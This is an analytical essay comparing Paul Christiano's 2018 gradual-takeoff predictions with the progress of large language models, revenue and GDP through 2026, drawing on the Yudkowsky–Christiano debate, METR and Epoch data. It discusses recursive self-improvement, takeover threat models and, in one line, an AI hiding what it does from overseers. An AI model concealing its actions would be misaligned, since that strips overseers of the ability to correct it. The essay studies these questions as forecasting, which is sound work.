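# How Paul Christiano's 2018 takeoff predictions compare with the progress of large language models

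## What Christiano predicted in 2018 and what would count against it

*Takeoff* is the period when AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who work on AI safety have argued for many years about how long it will last, and the answer affects what they should do now. If takeoff is gradual, researchers can experiment on systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to react. If it is sudden, the necessary safety methods must already exist when it starts.

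Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. At OpenAI he worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In February 2018 he argued in a blog essay, "Takeoff speeds", that takeoff would probably be gradual.

Christiano expected AI to end up overwhelmingly powerful. He thought an *intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI, was very likely. He disagreed with others about what would happen before anyone had *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, or *superintelligence*, AI much better than people at almost every cognitive task. In a *fast takeoff*, AI has comparatively small effects until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.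 In a *slow takeoff*, AI short of AGI already has very large effects, so AGI arrives in a world that is already changing extremely fast.

The term "slow takeoff" is confusing because Christiano uses it to mean that AI has larger effects earlier. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term for a process lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff can be over within a few years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander later compared this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher or lower than its neighbours but the slope is still too steep to ski down comfortably.

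### The argument from slightly worse versions

Christiano starts from a general claim about technology, quoted in full in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a forum summary of the later debate. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build it first. Christiano concludes that a slightly less intelligent AI will exist before an incredibly intelligent one. He argues that this weaker AI would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the transformation would begin with it.

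He also puts the point in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made huge profits for six months. A fast takeoff requires that nobody did this.

The argument requires the precursor to be both cheaper and "almost as good", since a cheaper but useless precursor would not support it. Most of the criticism has been of the "almost as good" claim. Christiano thought the historical record supported his argument, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

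Three claims are bundled together here, and different evidence would count against each:

- *Continuous progress*: AI capabilities improve without a jump far above the earlier trend. They may improve rapidly, and the pace may accelerate. A large, sudden break in performance on tasks that many people were already working hard on would count against this.
- *Large effects before AGI*: weaker AI transforms the world first. Christiano imagined AI strong enough to produce growth of about 50% a year arriving some years before AI strong enough to produce 100%. The arrival of AGI in an economy that still looked ordinary would count against this.
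- *The doubling test*: world output, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Only a one-year doubling without the earlier four-year one would refute this.

Someone can easily accept the claim about continuous progress and deny the other two. Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

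### The arithmetic of the doubling test

At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and an eight-year doubling about 9%. At 3%, roughly the world's recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Growth would have to average about six times that rate over four years to produce the doubling Christiano has in mind.

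Two invented paths show what passes and what fails. Both start from an output of 100.

| Year | Growth, doubling annually | Output at year's end | Growth, rising tenfold annually from year 3 | Output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 30% | 142 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 300% | 568 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 | | |
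| 7 | 192% | 1,284 | | |

On the path where the growth rate doubles annually, output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, since 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 is about 2.18. Year 6 falls just short of a doubling, and year 7 is the first calendar year that achieves one, so the path passes. On the tenfold path, output grows only by a factor of 1.03³ × 1.30, or about 1.42, over years 1 to 4, and then quadruples in year 5. That path fails, even though year 4 had ten times the normal growth rate. The result depends on how long the intermediate stage lasts, since a second year at 30% would not have been enough to pass (1.03² × 1.30² is about 1.79), but a third would have been (1.30³ is about 2.20).

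The test is also weaker than Christiano's own picture of the future. A world that spent two years at 50% growth would pass, because its output would multiply by 2.25. But a world that grew 20% a year for four years and then jumped straight to 300% would also pass, without any period of 50% growth in between.

Christiano also said that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Whether a growth path meets this condition can depend on how the condition is read. AI Impacts reads it strictly, so that the longer doubling must finish before the shorter one begins. On that reading, the path whose growth rate doubles every year fails. Its first two-year doubling, in calendar years, covers years 5 and 6, and output grows only by a factor of about 1.7 over the preceding eight years, assuming 3% growth before year 1. Debate since 2018 has mostly been about the four-year condition,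 which this path meets on either reading.

A pass becomes known as soon as a four-year doubling is complete. A failure becomes known only when output has doubled within a year, which might be rather late to find out. Until one of these happens the test has no result, and a decade of 3% growth would not refute Christiano. (Critics also object to world output as a measure of AI's importance.)

A fast takeoff by this criterion would be the first in about five thousand years, but not the first ever, if estimates of Neolithic output can be trusted. AI Impacts used estimates of world output going back to prehistory to check whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently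 without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, though the records for that time are sparse. The second exception roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. There have been no exceptions since 3000 BC, even during the Industrial Revolution.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, replied at length in September 2021. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains his comments on the essay, followed by a live argument with Christiano. The two resumed the argument a week later with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

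Yudkowsky began by calling the framing of "slow" disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later in calendar time. Those effects come "earlier" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date is disputed. He also said that the essay's fast scenario, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, did not describe his view. In his main scenario, growth stays near 5% and then everybody dies. Christiano's comparison is correct if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, since it concerns how much AI has already done by then, but it doesn't show whether big changes will come sooner in calendar time. When Yudkowsky asked about an early end, Christiano agreed that his prediction would have been wrong if something on the scale of a star-enclosing megastructure appeared in 2025.

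Yudkowsky and Christiano spent far longer on chimpanzees. Yudkowsky says a chimpanzee has at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world, so a slightly worse version of the human brain was not almost as good. Christiano had anticipated the example and thought it the best argument against him. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A process can steadily improve the trait it selects for while other traits change abruptly. He says AI companies will select for usefulness directly, so they would not leave a large, cheap improvement unused.

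Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, yet the resulting abilities generalised to nuclear engineering. So a fairly small change of design can produce a huge amount of generality, whatever the selection was for. Christiano's answer explains why the jump in evolution need not recur, but it does not rule out a similar change in AI. In the later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the brains of elephants and birds. Christiano guessed that chimpanzees and humans differ mainly in brain size, or in "more of the same" changes that accompany it. Yudkowsky thought that if size were enough, larger animals would have developed human-level intelligence first. Astral Codex Ten concluded that nobody should put much weight on the analogy with evolution.

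Yudkowsky's more general point is that a smooth change can have abrupt consequences when it crosses a threshold. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction had an almost critical predecessor, perhaps an hour earlier, that produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will behave well, but one that can hide everything may not. He also thought that regulation would keep intermediate AI out of the economic statistics. Companies can already design a vaccine in a day, but then they have to wait for permission to sell it.

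Christiano answers that large jumps happen where few people have been trying, and become rarer as investment turns a field into an industry. Both sides' favourite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Few people had worked seriously on Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem. The example still weakened his case somewhat, because he first estimated that AlphaZero, a successor program, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated and got about ten. For AI in general, he expected any late entrant to face competitors who had already spent trillions of dollars. On regulation, he and Cotra pointed to chips, factories, solar panels and data centres, which can grow enormously without permission to build houses or sell medicines.

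Yudkowsky was not convinced that spending would cover every path. He thought important inventions often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a busy field, so a trillion dollars spent on AI would not guarantee that much had gone to the method that mattered. The historical record partly supports both men. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts a separate AI Impacts study of 38 technological trends, which found ten events with large, robust discontinuities. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so their result doesn't estimate how common jumps are. Many of the jumps were also in features of little practical value, such as the height reached by shells from a German siege gun in the First World War.

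Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most precisely about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not work that way. In a nuclear pile, if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction dies away, but if the average is 1.001, it keeps growing. He expects AI to cross a similar threshold and then "foom", his word for very rapid self-improvement.

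Christiano proposed measuring how long any given AI would take to foom by its own efforts. He guessed that this time falls smoothly, perhaps halving each year. AI would take over its own development once it could do the work about as fast as human researchers. If human-led progress doubles AI's output every year, the next doublings might take six months, then three. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years must exist before one able to foom in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come *more than two years* before. Cotra suggested that they disagreed because the time to foom drops at some point from infinity to a finite number, which Yudkowsky expects to be small and Christiano expects to be large. No measurement available in 2021 could settle this. Alexander sided with Christiano because AI tools were already helping programmers a little, and because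 he thought positive evidence was needed to expect an abrupt change that was not yet visible.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would falsify his favoured prediction, but he had thought that outcome fairly likely.

### What each side ruled out

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to name things that should not happen before world output had doubled in four years, and Christiano and colleagues recorded several. He did not expect prototypes of factories that build factories in under two years, or automated researchers that could carry out the kind of machine-learning experiments done in 2020 without human input. He ruled out an AI that had little economic value but passed a competently run Turing test, in which a capable judge, allowed to practise, tries to tell it from a person. He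 also ruled out giant projects by Google to automate itself that had no large effects outside the company. Christiano pointed out that such things might come at the beginning of the four years in which output doubles. An automated researcher in an economy growing at 3% would therefore be evidence against him, though not conclusive until some time had passed.

When asked what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world, Christiano named low growth in the AI industry, AI that looked very smart but added little value, and any big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance.

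Yudkowsky ruled out less. He was confident that no four-year doubling would come before the end of the world he foresaw. He agreed that Christiano would be shown to be right if a company geared up to build a factory that could fully duplicate itself, including its mines and chips. World growth of 10% a year clearly caused by AI would look to him like the start of Christiano's scenario, although his own view did not rule it out. He thought that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project should move an observer slightly towards Christiano's view, and that spending $10 trillion should move them a great deal, perhaps by a factor of twenty.

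Yudkowsky mostly declined to make predictions about the years before that. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, the revenue of coding models, or any quantity Yudkowsky chose. "I don't think I know numbers," Yudkowsky answered. He did offer a weak general forecast that AI would continue to take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans. He also expected that a GPT-style model would need a large change of architecture before it really understood what it was doing. On most other questions he would defer to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, who mostly extend existing trends.

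In comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly agreed on why they were stuck. Yudkowsky said his own story looks like business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while Christiano's looks like smooth growth that ends the world smoothly, so both would predict much the same straight-line trends for the next few years. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not then cite those years as proof that people like Christiano keep being surprised. For the same reason, a smooth trend that both men expected is also poor evidence for Christiano's view. They needed about three more months to find a question on which they differed enough to bet, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

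## What the record of AI capabilities shows

Large language models have become the main test of Christiano's claim about continuous progress. Their progress has accelerated several times and may have jumped a few times. How large these changes look depends a good deal on the metric.

### Prediction error and individual skills

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Its average prediction error is called *loss*. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law as the computing power used for training increases. They measured an exponent of about 0.05, so using ten times the computing power multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The relationship held as computing power varied by a factor of millions.

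GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a loss close to the curve predicted from smaller models. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Measured by loss alone, neither model was a jump from the earlier trend.

Individual skills improved much less evenly. GPT-3's developers tested models of several sizes on two-digit addition. The second-largest got about half the sums right, and the largest got nearly all of them. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in roughly the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth.

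A smooth improvement can produce both patterns. Suppose an answer needs five correct steps in a row. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) argues that such all-or-nothing scoring explains much of the apparent abruptness.

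That is a fair reply to someone who thinks something discontinuous happened inside the model. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who argued that smooth changes can have abrupt consequences. For example, a model that gets four out of five steps right may be useless to someone who needs the final answer. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss, but nobody could reliably predict most of the skills it would have.

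### Time horizons

*Time horizons* are an attempt to measure ability in units that mean something outside a benchmark. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model. The curve has the form

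P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. The hours are a person's. The AI may need far less time.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | Horizon | Average doubling time since the row above |
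|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last column is calculated from rounded figures, but METR's fuller data show a similar acceleration. The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. This raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold.

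None of the steps was enormous. GPT-3.5 managed about 30 seconds and GPT-4 managed 4 minutes, a gain of three doublings, which would take 21 months at the seven-month pace. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 about a year before it released GPT-4, so GPT-4 was perhaps nine months ahead of the trend, compared with Christiano's revised estimate of ten years for AlphaZero. Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published that August, he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps, even though companies had trained several models on a much bigger scale than GPT-4.

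The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long horizons are also estimated from few tasks. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

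Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 and o1 have time horizons near the two ends of that range, so some of the growth between them was easy to achieve. Later growth was harder, so the chart probably understates how much AI has accelerated since then.

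### Whether a change of slope counts

Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method from exam scoring. The method assigns each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, so that the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))). Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released fourteen months later, scores 150.

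Epoch found that the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

The doubling of the slope was not a discontinuity by Christiano's standard. He measured AlphaZero's jump by how many years of earlier progress had arrived at once. When a slope doubles, progress pulls ahead of the old trend gradually, by one month after a month and by one year after a year. This gives observers time to notice, which is most of what people wanted from continuity. A fiftyfold increase in slope would not be a discontinuity by this standard either, but it would leave observers little time.

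The arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer, may have brought something closer to a jump in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models worked best. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth, accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish that there was a jump. These three measures focused heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. The fourth, a set of unusual coding problems with five attempts and no outside tools allowed, showed no acceleration.

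Reasoning models also mildly support Christiano's view of where breakthroughs come from. OpenAI, the best-known company in a crowded field, introduced them in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a strong rival by January 2025.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

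In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too had given the outcome less than a 50% chance. His probability was about twice Christiano's, so the result should about double an observer's odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Someone who began with a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and treated the bet as a clean test of it, would move to about 46%. Christiano had written beforehand that a win for Yudkowsky might move him from 30% to 50%.

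The bet was not a very clean test of whether progress is smooth, because it concerned how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and steady progress can also produce an early win. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of that year's gold threshold, although they needed up to three days for a problem. There was therefore no sudden leap from incompetence to gold. Christiano was still wrong about the speed of progress in a field where he had looked up the questions and medal thresholds, which is a reason to trust his other forecasts a little less.

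### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026 the companies were using AI for much of their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates how much difference this made. METR's researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

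METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

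METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can hardly check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI caused the speed-up. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when its AI agents were too weak to be responsible, and progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. That would also help to explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other companies. METR thought other factors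 had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the pace a year later. Without the redacted evidence, it is hard to choose between these accounts.

The shape of the acceleration is also in dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos, a larger class of model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out a step with no change of pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gets a good fit from a step combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep. The first Mythos model scored roughly 8 points above the Opus model of two months before, a gain that had previously taken about half a year. If that was a jump, it amounted to a few months of progress at the earlier pace.

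### The break in pretraining loss

A much larger break appeared in pretraining loss, which had once been the smoothest measure. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because under a power law, loss falls by less each year when computing power grows by a constant factor annually.

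The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It could also quickly use the computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the old slope was unusually flat, and dividing by it exaggerates the break. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which he co-founded. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's.

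Techkoll also reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index has a break matching the 2026 one in OpenAI's loss. With GPT-3, by contrast, particular skills improved suddenly while loss stayed on its trend. The 2026 break may be missing from the indexes partly because pretraining is only one part of training. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The clearest break in the record is therefore in a measure loosely connected to what AI can do.

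### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's objection

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 argument and now works at METR, thinks the Anthropic result is more significant than a factor of two suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour the result would require. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if overall progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times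 the labour, with a wide margin of error, and Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

If better AI then speeds up the researchers further, the acceleration compounds. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. Christiano had described the same kind of curve in 2021, with each doubling quicker than the last. Such a path has no jump, but it could still end before the economy had much time to respond.

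Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to the measurements behind such forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the same models' benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, benchmark scores imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios for that date imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

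The 26.7-hour figure is converted from the Epoch index, not measured directly by METR. An 80% threshold is also very hard to meet on real work. If a quarter of the requests at some length are impossible or hopelessly vague, no AI can complete 80% of the requests at that length. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company Cotra was writing about.

A constant gap would matter less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is a delay of only about a year and a half if horizons double every 3.5 months. Naam's more damaging observation is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the current level.

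METR has found some of the same weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug with a known test.

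### When AI does the research

Most of the record of smooth progress comes from years when people did nearly all the research, a period in which Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected roughly straight trend lines. They disagreed most sharply about what happens when AI takes over the research, and the evidence on that covers about a year and comes mostly from one company.

The available evidence fits Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But the nuclear pile to which Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI would also pass through such a stage. If each neutron produces *k* others on average and *k* is below 1, a steady outside source of neutrons is multiplied by 1/(1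 − *k*). At *k* = 0.5 the source is doubled, but the reaction still dies away without it. In AI research, the outside source is human researchers. A doubling of their progress is not enough to determine how near AI is to the threshold of *k* = 1, or how fast it will cross it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. He updated strongly towards an early date for full automation and moderately towards continued acceleration. He thinks a twofold speed-up is enough to refute economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent any large gain. The shortage could still limit progress later, when AI supplies far more research labour than the available chips can support.

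## What revenue, investment and GDP show

Christiano's other two claims were that weaker AI would transform the economy before AGI arrived and that world output would pass the doubling test. So far, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, while world output has grown at its usual rate.

### The revenue argument

In 2023 Christiano proposed using revenue to learn about takeoff before the doubling test gives a result. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. They should earn less if it is fast, but nobody says how much less. Christiano suggested spreading the fast-takeoff prediction evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, which gives each factor of ten a sixth of the probability.

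He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, two orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range. The chance of revenue reaching that level was 2/3 under fast takeoff and close to 1 under slow takeoff, so reaching it should multiply the odds of slow takeoff by 3/2. At $100 billion, only a third of the range's orders of magnitude are left, and the total factor is 3.

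Revenue has now roughly reached that level. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The figure matches Christiano's measure only loosely, since annualising overstates what two fast-growing companies earned over the previous twelve months, but the figure also leaves out Google and all other companies.

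Someone who initially gave fast takeoff a 30% chance and accepted the argument would now give it 12.5%. Anyone who already updated by a factor of 3/2 in 2023 has only a factor of 2 left to apply. Christiano allowed that $100 trillion would be a more generous upper end for the range. The range would then cover seven orders of magnitude, of which three remain, so the total update would fall to a factor of 7/3 and the 30% would become about 16%.

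Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is likely, denied that his view implies any such prediction. He did not regard large language models as early versions of AGI, so he would forecast their revenue from their abilities and the size of their markets. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which is sound even though it doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He also considered $1 billion a very low bar, since the translation industry is worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

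Christiano replied that expecting a fast takeoff implies a prediction about weaker AI, because if systems short of AGI transform the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition. He argued that some level of revenue from those systems must therefore count as evidence against a fast takeoff. Byrnes could say that $1 trillion is possible before a fast takeoff and $10 trillion is not, but Christiano asked what principle would justify that distinction.

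Christiano seems right that the evidence has to count somewhere. But the factor of 3 comes from a distribution he chose for his opponents. A believer in fast takeoff who had given a 90% chance to revenue passing $100 billion would update by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The translation example helps Byrnes less now, since $100 billion is more than the whole translation industry earns. The same sum is less than a thousandth of world output, and a hundredth of the $10 trillion at which Christiano's range ends. Christiano also conceded that evidence of this kind can never favour fast takeoff. If one person expects the world to end at noon and another expects it to end at a random time before noon, every minute that passes without the world ending is evidence against the second person's view.

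### Building AI and using it

World growth has not accelerated. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A war in the Middle East has raised energy prices, but the IMF believes strong AI investment is offsetting the damage (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Growth in 2026 would probably have been lower without AI investment.

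Growth looks stronger in the United States. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. But quarterly rates vary a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) lists 4% for the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% for the fourth. The IMF expects 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

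Investment explains much of the strong quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports the first official estimates, which show that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% as data centres competed with it for resources.

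Most of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. When a company buys a server, the purchase counts as investment immediately, even if the server never does anything useful. Statisticians then subtract imports, so a chip made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output, not America's. If using AI helps people and machines produce more than before, that should appear as higher productivity, or output per hour of work.

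US productivity growth shows no obvious break from its past trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, when growth was about the American average since the Second World War. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher annual rate for the latest quarter alone, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Some of the 3.6% may well come from AI, but one quarter is not enough to tell.

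The IMF also distinguishes between building AI and using it. According to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), the IMF's October outlook treats AI investment as already raising demand, but leaves open when AI will raise productivity and by how much. Studies have found large gains on particular tasks but small ones across whole economies. In an IMF scenario where AI investment pays off unusually well, world output is 0.6% higher by 2029 than in the baseline.

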